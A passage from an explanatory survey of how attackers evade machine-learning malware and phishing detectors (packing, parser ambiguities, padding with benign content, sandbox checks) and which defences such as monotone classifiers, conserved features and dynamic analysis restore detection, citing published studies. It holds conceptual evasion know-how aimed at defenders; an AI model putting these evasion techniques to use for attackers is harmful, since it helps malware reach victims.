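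Attackers can also hide the harmful part inside more layers. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), which covers the second quarter, describes a campaign that used nested emails, calendar invitations and a redirect through Microsoft's own authentication service to deliver malware. A detector has to follow the whole chain before its features can describe what the victim eventually receives.

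### What survives packing

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores the original when the program runs. A detector that analyzes the file without running it mostly reads the packed bytes. Software companies also pack their programs, often to protect their intellectual property.

In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues tested how much useful information remains in a program after packing. They ran about 50,000 Windows programs through nine existing packers, although no packer could handle every program. They then trained random forests on 56,543 features extracted without running the files. When they trained and tested on one packer at a time, the classifier missed 3% to 9% of the malware, with false positive rates of 4% to 10%.

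They also trained classifiers on one kind of information at a time. The test sets had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information in the packed file | Accuracy using only this information |
|---|---|
| Header fields, such as the size of the initialised data | Above 90% for all nine packers |
| Properties of the file's sections, such as size and randomness | 91% to 97% |
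| Record of the tools that built the program | 89% for one packer that kept it; four others removed it from most files |
| Names of imported system functions | 89% for one packer; not useful for three others |
| Short sequences of machine instructions | About 50% for three packers, 66% to 89% for the other six |

So packing leaves some differences between malicious and benign programs, but many of these have little to do with what a program does. For example, most packers preserved the headers of archive files embedded in a program, which were more common in benign files. The researchers could make detected malware pass as benign by inserting byte sequences common in benign programs, without changing its behavior.

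The surviving clues also varied between packers. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a classifier on each of nine packers after training it on the other eight. The false positive rate was between 5% and 17% for six of the packers, but 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. A classifier trained on any of those three did well on that same packer, so these failures were mostly due to gaps in the training data. Adding samples from the missing packer would probably have helped, but malware authors often write their own packers.

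The researchers then built a packer that encrypts the whole program. A classifier trained on files from this packer reached about 73% accuracy, mainly by using file size and byte randomness. The benign programs in the collection happened to be larger, and an attacker can easily make a file larger. When the researchers removed those two features and selected the others again on balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%. This is strong evidence of a feature blind spot, because the packed file still contains the key to decrypt the program, but these features don't capture that information.

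Flagging every packed file would also flag many benign ones. Among the files that Aghakhani and colleagues collected from a security company, about 75% of the malicious files were packed, but so were up to half of the benign ones. When the researchers packed 613 harmless programs from Windows 10 with a commercial packer, more than ten antivirus tools flagged 564 of them.

Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* describes how antivirus companies tried to recover the original code. They first built emulators that carried out the unpacking steps, and malware authors added checks for emulators. Defenders then ran whole programs in isolated test environments, and malware authors began checking for those too.

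### Files that two programs read differently

The detector and the application that opens a file usually have separate parsers. If the two parsers interpret the same bytes differently, the detector's features describe something other than what the victim opens. The malformed PDFs that made several parsers fail are a simple case. In a subtler case, the detector parses the file without an error but recovers different content than the application does.

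Network detectors have the same problem. A message may reach a computer in several pieces, and if two pieces overlap, different programs may keep different ones. Fogla and colleagues note that attackers can exploit such ambiguities to stop a detector from recognising an attack. Retraining the detector on the message it wrongly assembled can't recover the content that the target computer reads.

A web page can change after it loads, so a detector may record something different from what the victim sees. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, a security vendor's catalogue of phishing techniques, describes a kit that encodes the text of its login form and has the victim's browser decode it. A detector that reads only the page's source code doesn't find the words the victim sees. A detector that takes a screenshot avoids this problem, but it still records a different page from the one the victim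 sees if it takes the screenshot before the logo appears.

Blocking every file that a parser can't read would stop some of these attacks, but it would also block harmless files with formatting errors that ordinary applications tolerate.

### How often do real attackers do this on purpose?

Phishers clearly change their pages and emails to get past automated defences. There is much less evidence that they calculate changes against a particular machine-learning model, as many research attacks do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from an attack of this kind. (A gradient shows which small changes to the input would lower the detector's score fastest.)

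The researchers also studied a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022, its model gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages differed from anything in the training data, which suggests gaps in that data more than careful imitation of benign pages. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found techniques known for decades.

Experts can evade a detector without computing gradients. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few test submissions as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of test submissions is a poor measure of effort.

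Evidence is similarly scarce in intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that nobody has concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade a network detector. Outsiders normally have no access to the model, and the detector isn't built to answer their queries. The paper argues that simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers.

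An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work best, much as EvadeML does with PDFs. So finding no gradient attacks doesn't show that attackers never adapt to a model.

Reports of "real-world" attacks also need checking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and gives several reasons to discount them. One is that academics carried out some of the attacks without malicious intent, even when the target was a production system.

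The intention behind a change is often unclear. Malware authors used packers to evade detectors based on fixed patterns long before machine learning was common, so a packed file is weak evidence that its author had a learned detector in mind. The CAPTCHA pages and encoded login forms are better evidence of deliberate evasion, but they hide content from many kinds of automated scanner, so an attacker can use them without knowing which model a company uses.

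Language models may make such changes easier. Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign that probably used AI-generated code to disguise its payload. The attackers appear to have used AI to prepare the code in advance, rather than building malware that calls a language model to rewrite itself as it spreads.

All this evidence is weakest for successful mimicry. The researchers noticed the 9,000 phishing pages because the detector was uncertain about them. A page that closely matched benign pages could have received a confident benign score, which would have kept it out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues also leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

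## When does a different learning algorithm restore detection?

Padding, swapping and hiding content all change what the features record. After such a change, a different learning algorithm can restore detection only if the features still separate malicious inputs from benign ones. If they do, the new algorithm may remove a model-class limit by drawing a boundary that the old model class didn't contain. It may also give safer verdicts in regions with no training data, which closes a training gap before anyone has collected samples from it.

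### Richer models on the same features

In the four-position example, no linear rule could separate the two classes, but a two-level decision tree made no errors. Real detectors seldom give such a clear result. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) compared linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. The twelve existing detectors it tested all used the same 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as permissions and function calls. Each detector was first trained on apps from 2021. Every month after that, a simulated analyst labelled the 400 new apps that the detector had classified with the least confidence, and the detector was updated with those labels. The results cover 30 months from July 2022.

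The attack adds up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to a malicious one. The attacker knows the whole model and at each step picks the piece that lowers the score most. Herzog and colleagues applied each piece's recorded effect to the features instead of rebuilding the apps. When the training data contained no attacked apps, the attack succeeded on all the malware that the linear detector, the random forest, the boosted trees and four of the neural networks had caught.

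The researchers then let the attacked apps into the monthly labelling. The attack still succeeded every time against the linear detector, but its success rate fell to about 80% against the random forest and 81% against the boosted trees. This difference may reflect a limit of the linear model class. The four networks differed far more from each other, although they all received the same features. The attack succeeded on 97%, 83%, 55% and 26% of the malware they had caught. A richer model class may make recovery possible, but much seems to depend on how the defender trains it. The experiment can't fully separate a limit of the model class from a gap in training, because each detector chose its own 400 apps for labelling and so learned from different samples.

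### Enclosing the benign files

One-class classifiers draw a tight boundary around the benign training files, as described earlier, and flag everything outside it. They would flag a PDF with one script and 500 fonts, which the toy detector would treat as extremely harmless.

However, the algorithm draws this region without any malicious examples. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019), which deals with doctored photographs, points out that the region can therefore have the wrong shape and include manipulated images that a two-class classifier would have caught. To address this, the paper uses a combination of classifiers that Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2015. Three classifiers work from the same features. One is trained to separate the two classes, one is trained only on genuine images, and one only on manipulated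 images. A final one-class classifier takes their three scores as input and learns which combinations are normal for genuine images.

Suppose a typical benign file scores 0.1 for maliciousness, 0.9 for resemblance to benign files and 0.1 for resemblance to malware (the numbers are invented). A padded file in an empty region might score 0.1 on all three. It would pass on the two-class maliciousness score alone, but the final classifier flags it because benign files don't have that combination of scores.

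This protection leads to more false alarms whenever benign files change. Suppose the defender draws the boundary so that 1% of benign files fall outside it, which means 10,000 false alarms a week on the mail gateway described earlier. If a popular program then starts saving documents in a new way and 2% of benign files move outside the boundary, the gateway raises almost 30,000 false alarms a week until someone retrains the detector. A two-class detector might have passed most of those files.

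RAMDA, one of the networks in the Android comparison, works similarly. It flags an app if a classifier calls it malicious or if a second network can't reconstruct the app's features accurately. Herzog and colleagues set the reconstruction threshold so that it flagged 1% of the benign training apps. The full-knowledge attack succeeded on 64% of the malware RAMDA had caught, compared with at least 96% for every other existing detector without special protection against additions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reconstruction test, but the result fits the idea that a closed region is harder for an attacker to reach than an open one. Attackers can still often reach it, and enclosing the benign files doesn't protect against malware that has the same features as the files inside.

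### Rules whose score added content cannot lower

A *monotone* rule is one whose score never falls when a feature value rises. For a linear rule, this means having no negative weights. If the toy detector's font weight changes from −0.5 to 0, the score becomes

g(x) = 3 × (number of scripts) − 1.

The malicious file with one script scores 2, and it still scores 2 after the attacker has added four fonts or four thousand.

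The general argument is just as short. Suppose that the attacker can only add content and that adding content never lowers a feature value. Then every feature of the altered file φ(T(z)) is at least as large as in the original φ(z), so

g(φ(T(z))) ≥ g(φ(z)).

If the detector flagged the original, it also flags every altered version. This holds no matter how much the attacker adds or how much the attacker knows about the model.

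The features have to be suitable, though, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), by Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, notes that histograms usually aren't. If the toy detector recorded the proportion of keywords that are /JavaScript, adding four fonts would lower that proportion from 1/2 to 1/6, and the attack would work again. The paper also proves that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone classifier on transformed features. So a detector that withstands additions has to be monotone in some sense, even if its designer never imposed the constraint.

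*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes monotone boosted trees trained on data from more than a million Windows programs. In a test that accounted for when programs appeared, the classifier caught 62% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper reports a loss of about 13% compared with an unrestricted classifier, which would therefore have caught about 75% of the malware if the loss is in percentage points, or about 71% if it is proportional. On the gateway, the monotone classifier would miss roughly 90 to 130 more malicious files a week than an unrestricted one if nobody tried to evade detection.

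The loss arises because a monotone rule cannot treat anything in a file as evidence that the file is harmless. The original toy detector gives a benign order form with one script and ten fonts a score of 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and passes it, while the monotone version gives it 2 and raises a false alarm. To pass the form, a monotone rule must also pass every file whose counts are no higher, including the malicious file with one script and one font. An attacker could add nine fonts to that file and give it exactly the same features as the form, after which no classifier could tell them apart. A monotone rule therefore gives up the ability to separate files that an attacker could make identical in this way, even if no attacker ever does so.

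Herzog and colleagues appear to have counted such cases. With the usual 10,000 features, about 32% of the malicious apps had all their features present in a single benign app. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features and 3% with every feature in the apps. A monotone detector needn't miss all of these malicious apps, because the same few benign apps may contain the features of many of them, and the defender could accept false alarms on those few. Even so, much of the lost detection seems to come from the features rather than the monotone rule.

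They also tested monotone versions of several models on the same 10,000 features. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Under attack" means that the attacker altered all the malware and the altered apps entered the monthly updates. The monotone models score the same with and without the attack because it never succeeded against them.

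| Model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Monotone, with or without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| Set-based network | 42.9 | 33.7 | 35.0 |

A defender who expects this attack does far better with the monotone version of the linear model or the trees. The constraint lowers DeepDrebin's score so much that the ordinary network scores higher even under attack, although it then misses more than half the malware it would otherwise catch. The two set-based networks score about the same under attack, so the choice between them depends on how often attacks happen. These are single scores, and a defender would also need the detection and false positive rates behind them.

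The set-based network loses less because it keeps only the largest contribution to each of its internal values, so an extra feature can never lower them. Only the last step then needs non-negative weights. DeepDrebin's first layer instead adds up a contribution from every feature, so a harmless feature with a negative contribution can cancel a suspicious one. When only its last layer had non-negative weights, DeepDrebin's F1 fell to 17.5, and the attack still succeeded every time.

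Herzog and colleagues' final design, MalSets, is a monotone set-based network that uses every feature string in an app, including strings that first appeared after training. Part of its advantage over the older monotone detectors comes from this change of features rather than from the learning algorithm. MalSets reached an F1 of 38.4, against 48.1 for the same network without the monotonicity constraint.

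Monotone rules protect only against added features. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" removes a suspicious feature and adds a harmless one, so the score can fall. Packing can remove many features at once. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or disguise features in Android apps, but did not test such attacks. The guarantee also does not cover malware that the detector missed even before any changes. Attackers could also poison the training data by putting suspicious features into harmless apps, so that the next update gives those features less weight.

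### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack built against one model often works on another model trained on the same features. This *transfer* happens because models trained on similar data tend to learn the same associations. If harmless PDFs usually contain many fonts, a linear rule, a forest and a neural network may all learn to treat many fonts as a sign that a file is harmless, and a file padded with fonts can evade all three. Papernot and colleagues drew attention to transfer between different kinds of model in 2016 and used it to attack models whose internals they couldn't inspect. The PDF attacks that used a substitute model trained on 100 files also worked because of transfer.

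An attacker may not even need a substitute model. In one of Herzog and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew nothing about the detector and added up to 100 randomly chosen pieces of benign code to the malware. Of the malware each detector had previously caught, 67% now evaded the linear detector, 68% the boosted trees, 79% the random forest and 50% DeepDrebin. Replacing the linear detector with a random forest would not have improved resistance to this attack.

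A new model can also look stronger than it is because the attack doesn't suit it. The full-knowledge attack succeeded every time against both the linear detector and DeepDrebin, a neural network. AdvDroidZero, another attack in the comparison, submits altered apps to the detector and uses the scores to guide its search. It succeeded on 78% of the malware that the linear detector had caught, but on only 30% for DeepDrebin. A test using only AdvDroidZero would therefore have suggested that switching to a neural network cut evasion by more than half. The random forest's better result in the FlashBuster experiment has the same weakness. An attack carried over from the old model can show that the new one is weak, but if the attack fails, that is little evidence that the new model is strong.

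### Seven model types and twelve years of Android apps

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) measured transfer while the apps were changing. It used KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps dated from 2008 to 2020. One part contains 36,755 benign and 41,382 malicious apps that ran on real phones, and the other contains 35,246 benign and 28,745 malicious apps that ran on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Each app has 166 *static* features, which record the permissions and other declarations in its package, and 288 *dynamic* features, which count the system calls it made while running.

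The researchers trained seven types of model: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, convolutional networks and three kinds of recurrent network (designed for sequences). They computed the attacks on a substitute model, logistic regression, which is a simple linear model, and then tested the altered feature vectors on those seven models.

The researchers compared three ways of training and testing a detector. In the same-year test, training and test apps came from the same year. In the cross-year test, a model trained on one year's apps classified apps from other years without any updates. In the expanding-window test, the model was trained on all apps up to a given year and tested on later ones. Two controls helped explain the results. One used a sample of the expanding window about the size of a single year's data, and the other used only the latest three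 years.

The main attack, the standard FGSM, takes a single step in the direction that most increases the substitute's error. It changed between four and five static features per app on average. The table gives percentages for the emulator first, then for the real phones. "Attack success" is the share of initially correct verdicts that the attack reversed.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
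|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year | 80.7 / 86.1 | 49.8 / 59.6 | 22.2 / 18.2 |
| Static | All years so far | 82.7 / 87.4 | 56.3 / 61.5 | 25.6 / 23.6 |
| Static | All years so far, smaller sample | 80.5 / 86.5 | 53.9 / 64.2 | 28.8 / 18.8 |
| Static | Latest three years | 80.7 / 86.0 | 50.8 / 53.0 | 29.8 / 27.8 |
| Dynamic | One year | 74.3 / 78.2 | 72.8 / 77.3 | 0.3 / 0.2 |
| Dynamic | All years so far | 60.5 / 69.3 | 57.2 / 66.6 | 3.1 / 2.6 |
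| Dynamic | All years so far, smaller sample | 53.9 / 65.1 | 49.1 / 62.6 | 2.6 / 2.3 |
| Dynamic | Latest three years | 63.4 / 68.8 | 60.4 / 67.5 | 2.9 / 1.5 |

With static features, an attack computed on a simple linear model changed only a handful of features, yet it reversed roughly a fifth of the correct verdicts of models that were mostly far more complex.

With static features, retraining on all earlier years raised accuracy under attack by 6.5 points on the emulator and 1.9 points on real phones, but the attack also reversed a larger share of the correct verdicts. With dynamic features, models trained on all earlier years were less accurate than models trained on one year, with or without an attack. So the abstract's claim that retraining reduces the loss of robustness fits the static results in this table much better than the dynamic ones. More data didn't always help either. With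 static features on real phones, training on about 3,700 apps gave better accuracy under attack than training on the full set of about 25,400, but with dynamic features the smaller sample did worse.

In all four combinations of device and feature type, accuracy under attack tended to fall further below its same-year level as the gap between training and test years grew. The rank correlations were between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that the loss grew with every increase in the gap. As far as the pooled results show, every type of model declined, but by different amounts. Forests and boosted trees were steadier than nearest-neighbour classifiers, especially when trained on the earliest years, and the neural networks did better when trained on recent apps.

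The tiny success rates for dynamic features don't show that system-call counts are hard to attack, because the researchers allowed each count to change by at most one, a very small change for a program that may make thousands of calls. Their second attack, SPSA, failed completely because rounding the features back to valid values removed nearly all its changes, and they warn against reading this failure as robustness. They altered feature vectors and built no apps. They attacked benign apps as well as malicious ones, so some of the reversed verdicts are false alarms, not evasions.

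The static figures contain an inconsistency. If a model is 80.7% accurate and an attack reverses 22.2% of its correct verdicts, accuracy should fall to about 63% at worst, but the table lists 49.8%. The difference may come from how the researchers combined results across years and models. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Combining detectors

If no single algorithm catches everything, a defender can run several and raise an alarm when any of them detects something. Tan and Maxion (2005), in *The Effects of Algorithmic Diversity on Anomaly Detector Performance*, explain that this practice assumes different detectors cover different parts of the space of anomalies, and so cover more of it together. They observed that nobody had measured whether this was true of anomaly detectors.

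Their earlier experiment with stide and a Markov detector shows why it may not be. The Markov detector found the inserted sequence in all 84 cases where stide did, and in the 28 where stide missed it. Adding the Markov detector to stide therefore increases coverage by a third, but adding stide to the Markov detector doesn't increase it at all. If the defender gives stide a window at least as long as the sequence, neither detector adds coverage to the other. The defender has to check which attacks each algorithm misses, because how different two algorithms look is a poor guide to how much they add to each other.

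Any extra coverage also has to be worth the extra false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 60% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. If their verdicts are independent within each class, together they catch 84%, with a false positive rate of almost 2%. If they miss the same malware but raise false alarms on different files, they still catch only 60%, with twice as many false alarms. Because evasions can transfer from one detector to another, shared misses are more likely during an attack than on ordinary test data. A fair comparison would allow a single detector the same 2% false positive rate, since it might catch just as much malware with a lower threshold.

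Detectors that use the same features share every feature blind spot, and combining their verdicts does not remove any of them, because the combination is still a classifier on those features.

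## When do different features restore detection?

To repair a feature blind spot, a defender must measure something new about the input. The new features must separate manipulated malware from benign inputs and be hard for the attacker to change. If ψ is a feature map that includes the new measurements, then reaching a detection rate D at a false positive rate F requires a total variation distance of at least D − F between the distributions of ψ(T(z)) for malicious files z and ψ for benign files. This must hold for every set of edits T that the attacker can feasibly make.

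Ratios and other functions of the old features don't count as new measurements. The toy PDF detector could instead record whether a script contacts an outside server. That could separate a script that checks a form from one that installs malware, if form-checking scripts rarely contact outside servers and the attacker can't do the same harm without contacting one.

### Structure and content in PDF files

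PDF malware is a good test because researchers have attacked detectors that measure different things about the same files. SL2013 and Hidost measure a file's structure by recording which paths its tree of objects contains. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. Hidost has fewer features because it merges paths with the same or similar meanings.

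PDFRate measures content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. Its designers published only 135 of its 202 features, so researchers usually attack a re-implementation called Mimicus. Tong and colleagues tested two versions of it. PDFRate-R uses the rescaled feature values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero. None of these detectors records what a script does.

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced EvadeML, the attack program described earlier, and tested it against Mimicus and SL2013. (Xu and colleagues call SL2013 "Hidost", a name that Tong and colleagues use only for the later version.) SL2013's designers had reported that the strongest mimicry attack they could devise raised the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. Against both detectors, EvadeML found a working evasive version of all 500 malicious PDFs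 in the study. On an ordinary desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for Mimicus and 5 minutes for SL2013.

In one case, inserting pages from a benign document lowered PDFRate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The original file had no fonts and the altered one had 70, and this difference affected the score more than any other. The exploit needed no fonts, and few malware authors had added any, so PDFRate had learned to treat their absence as a sign of malware.

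The PDF reader runs a script even if the /JavaScript keyword is missing, although the keyword looks much more closely tied to the attack. PDFRate counted these keywords, and 10,728 of the 16,985 evasive files that EvadeML produced against it had fewer of them than the originals.

Xu and colleagues then tested each detector on the files that had evaded the other. For 388 of the 500 original files, versions made to evade SL2013 also evaded PDFRate. Versions made to evade PDFRate also evaded SL2013 for only two. Inserting pages changes many keyword counts but adds few paths that affect SL2013's result, whereas changing the paths usually changes the counts too.

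A defender who replaced PDFRate with SL2013 would therefore have caught nearly all the existing attack files. But an attacker who then targeted SL2013 would have needed less computing time than before, because its structural features were easy to change.

The figures for SL2013 call for some caution because Tong and colleagues later found that EvadeML's code had calculated the wrong feature vectors. With the error fixed, SL2013 withstood the attack on 16 of 100 files instead of none. The error may also have affected the cross-evasion results, though probably not enough to explain the difference between 388 and 2.

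### Features that the malware needs

Tong and colleagues looked for *conserved features*, those an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. Their program deletes one object at a time from a malicious PDF and opens the remaining file in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that records what happens. If the file still behaves maliciously, the deleted object's path isn't conserved. If the malicious behaviour stops, the program replaces the object with one from a benign PDF and tests the file again. The path counts as conserved for that file only if both changes stop the malicious behaviour.

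Some files may need a path that others don't, so the program discards a path, along with any paths that depend on it, if the files that could do without it outnumber those that needed it by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B. Most of SL2013's eight lead to scripts or to actions that start when the file opens. One of the eight, /Pages, is also found in ordinary documents.

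Standard feature selection doesn't find these features, because it selects the features that best predict the labels in the training data. When Tong and colleagues used it to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. They had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on all 100 test files, because those features were hard for EvadeML to change. However, they didn't separate malicious files from benign ones well enough. At a false positive rate of 4%, the classifier missed 11% of ordinary malware. On the mail gateway described earlier, that would mean 40,000 false alarms and 110 missed malicious files a week.

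Tong and colleagues found a better use for them in retraining. They trained on about 10,000 PDFs, a little over half of them malicious, and simulated attacks on the feature vectors. Starting from a malicious vector x_M, the simulated attacker looks for a vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x_Mᵢ)²,

where f is the detector's score and λ sets the cost of making changes. The researchers retrained the detector on the resulting vectors over several rounds. They then ran the whole process again with one more rule, that xᵢ must equal x_Mᵢ for every conserved feature. This keeps the simulated attacker from removing something that a real attack needs.

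For comparison, they also retrained on working files that EvadeML made from 40 malicious PDFs. The table gives the percentage of 100 other malicious PDFs on which each detector withstood EvadeML.

| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on working files | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained on altered vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
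| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not tested |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

For the structural detectors, holding a handful of features fixed closed most or all of the gap between training on vectors and training on working files. It also reduced the damage to ordinary detection. When Tong and colleagues retrained Hidost without this constraint, it caught noticeably less ordinary malware at false positive rates below 1%, the range in which a mail gateway would have to operate. PDFRate-R's perfect result came with a similar drop in detection at false positive rates below about 1.5%.

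PDFRate-B withstood every attack without retraining, even though its features are a function of PDFRate-R's and contain less information. PDFRate-R had no feature blind spot here. Its features contained enough information to catch the altered files, as retraining showed, but its original rule used them badly. PDFRate-B records only whether each feature is zero or non-zero, so adding 70 fonts has no more effect than adding one, which leaves an attacker much less room to manipulate the features. Simplifying features can therefore make a detector harder to evade, but it can't separate files whose original features are identical.

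### How attackers get around conserved features

The detectors retrained on EvadeML's files did much worse against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to malware, evaded them every time in most tests. It never evaded the detectors retrained with conserved features held fixed. MalGAN altered only feature vectors, but for the structural detectors an attacker could make the same additions to real files.

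Two other attacks targeted the conserved features themselves. One put a malicious script into a benign PDF at a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, so the feature meant to reveal the script stayed at zero. The other wrote important keywords in an alternative notation that the PDF standard allows but Mimicus doesn't decode. A classifier using only PDFRate-B's four conserved features caught none of these files.

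A feature is therefore conserved only for a particular set of edits and a particular parser. The search tested the effect of removing or replacing an object, but not every way of achieving the same result elsewhere in the file. After retraining with conserved features fixed, PDFRate-B still withstood the notation attack on 98% of files, which Tong and colleagues call surprising. Its other 131 features may have been enough.

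The choice of test files also limits these results. All 500 files in the original EvadeML study exploited one of two vulnerabilities in Adobe's PDF reader, and Tong and colleagues drew their attack files from the same set. Malware that exploits something else may need different objects. In Tong and colleagues' ordinary test data, 14% of the malicious files contained no JavaScript.

### Running the file

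The PDF detectors above use only static features, which can be extracted without opening the file in a reader. Dynamic features can record what a program or document does when it runs or is opened, such as which files it changes and which servers it contacts. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a PDF exploited the reader and made it download and run four more programs. A sandbox recorded this behavior, which a list of structural paths can't show.

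Dynamic features can also reveal what packing hides, because a packed program has to restore its code before that code can run. They often record the harmful behavior itself, which the attacker can't simply leave out. So they may satisfy the separation and cost requirements where static features don't.

A sandbox records only what happens during the test. Xu and colleagues started with 9,688 malicious PDFs whose code contained network functions, but only 1,414, about 15%, showed malicious network activity in the sandbox. The researchers attribute this to imperfect network simulation and possibly to malware that checks whether it is in a sandbox. They also used a single version of the PDF reader, chosen because most samples targeted it, so exploits for other versions might not have worked.

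If malware detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there, its dynamic features are those of a harmless program, and retraining can't fix this. The defender needs a sandbox that the malware doesn't detect, or a recording of its behaviour on the victim's computer, where detection may come too late.

The same file can also give different results from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues ran each of their 500 PDFs ten times and recorded the web addresses and hosts each file tried to reach. On average, 95% of a file's runs gave its most common result, but for the least consistent file only half did.

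Dynamic features can cover a program's whole run and still omit the information needed to detect an attack. Wagner and Soto found a harmful sequence of system calls that Stide, which uses dynamic features, would accept because it ignores the calls' parameters. EvadeML's sandbox only checked whether an altered file repeated a known behaviour of the original, which is easier than recognising harm that hasn't been seen before, as a detector must.

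### When the old features are enough

Ordinary changes in malware may not require new features. *Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, compared two reasons why detectors lose accuracy over time. In *data-space drift*, the features stay the same but their values change, as when ransomware starts writing ten times as many files. In *feature-space drift*, new programs have features that the detector has never recorded, such as a new encryption library.

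They used Drebin's feature types and about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They trained one detector on the first three months and never updated it. They retrained a second every month on the latest three months of apps, but kept the 20,000 features selected in the first three months. They retrained a third in the same way, but also selected a new set of 20,000 features each time.

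The detector without retraining became much less accurate. The two retrained detectors performed almost identically for seven years, and the one with fixed features did slightly better towards the end. Over that period, the number of different features seen in the apps rose from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still appeared in any recent app, but they were enough for the fixed-feature detector to match the other retrained one. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with less training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other types of model.

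Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, where they updated or kept fixed only the features based on text strings, such as the names of imported functions. As before, updating these features made almost no difference. They conclude that changes in the data caused nearly all the loss of accuracy, and that retraining on the old features could repair it.

They found one exception, DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself using its own predictions as labels. Many of these labels were wrong, and adding new features improved the detector's accuracy. When the labels were correct, the new features made little difference.

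These results are good evidence that a defender should try retraining before redesigning the features. They are weaker evidence about deliberate evasion, because evaders choose changes that make malware look benign to the detector. Ordinary drift may instead expose a gap in the training data, by moving malware to an unfamiliar part of the feature space that is still far from benign files.

The choice of apps may also have made the old features look better. Chen and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did, and excluded the rest. Malware that only one to three products flagged would have been missing from the test, and malware that evaded them all would have been labelled benign.

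The "new features" in this study were also more strings of the kinds Drebin already records. The researchers didn't compare static features with dynamic ones, for example. Adding strings of the same kinds can still matter when attackers add benign content. In the 2026 study by Herzog and colleagues, when every feature was recorded, far fewer malicious apps had features that all appeared in a single benign app.

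### Newer features and evasive malware

EMBER2024 combines a revised set of features with a test set of malware that antivirus products initially missed. For Windows programs, Joyce and colleagues increased the number of features from 2,381 to 2,568. The additions include details of a program's digital signature, a search for 76 strings or patterns, and the Rich header. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the Rich header as undocumented metadata from Microsoft's linker, the tool that assembles a finished program.

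Another 88 features record errors and warnings from the parser. Packed or modified malware often doesn't parse correctly, so the detector can now use parsing problems as evidence. If parsing fails completely, the detector still records the file's size, its strings and how often each byte value occurs, so two malformed files are much less likely to end up with the same empty vector.

Joyce and colleagues measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are real as the detector catches more of the malware. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of malware in the test set. Their general classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set but only 0.572 on the initially missed malware.

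Part of that drop comes from the mix of files. The ordinary test had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, while the other had 6,315 malicious and 303,000 benign files. But Joyce and colleagues also tested 2,709 files from malware families that weren't in the training data, alongside the same benign files. Malware was even rarer in that test, yet the score was 0.899, so the initially missed files were much harder to detect than malware from new families.

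Some of the difficulty comes from the training rather than the features. A classifier trained on all six file types ranked an initially missed PDF below a random benign PDF in about 22% of pairs. A classifier trained only on PDFs had the same information about each file but made this error in about 9% of pairs, less than half as often.

For PDFs, that information consists of general measurements such as strings and byte frequencies. It doesn't include the structural paths that SL2013 uses, and Joyce and colleagues didn't test whether adding them would help. They also didn't compare the old and new Windows features on the same files, so their results show that evasive malware is still hard to detect, but not how much the new features helped.

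### What new features cost

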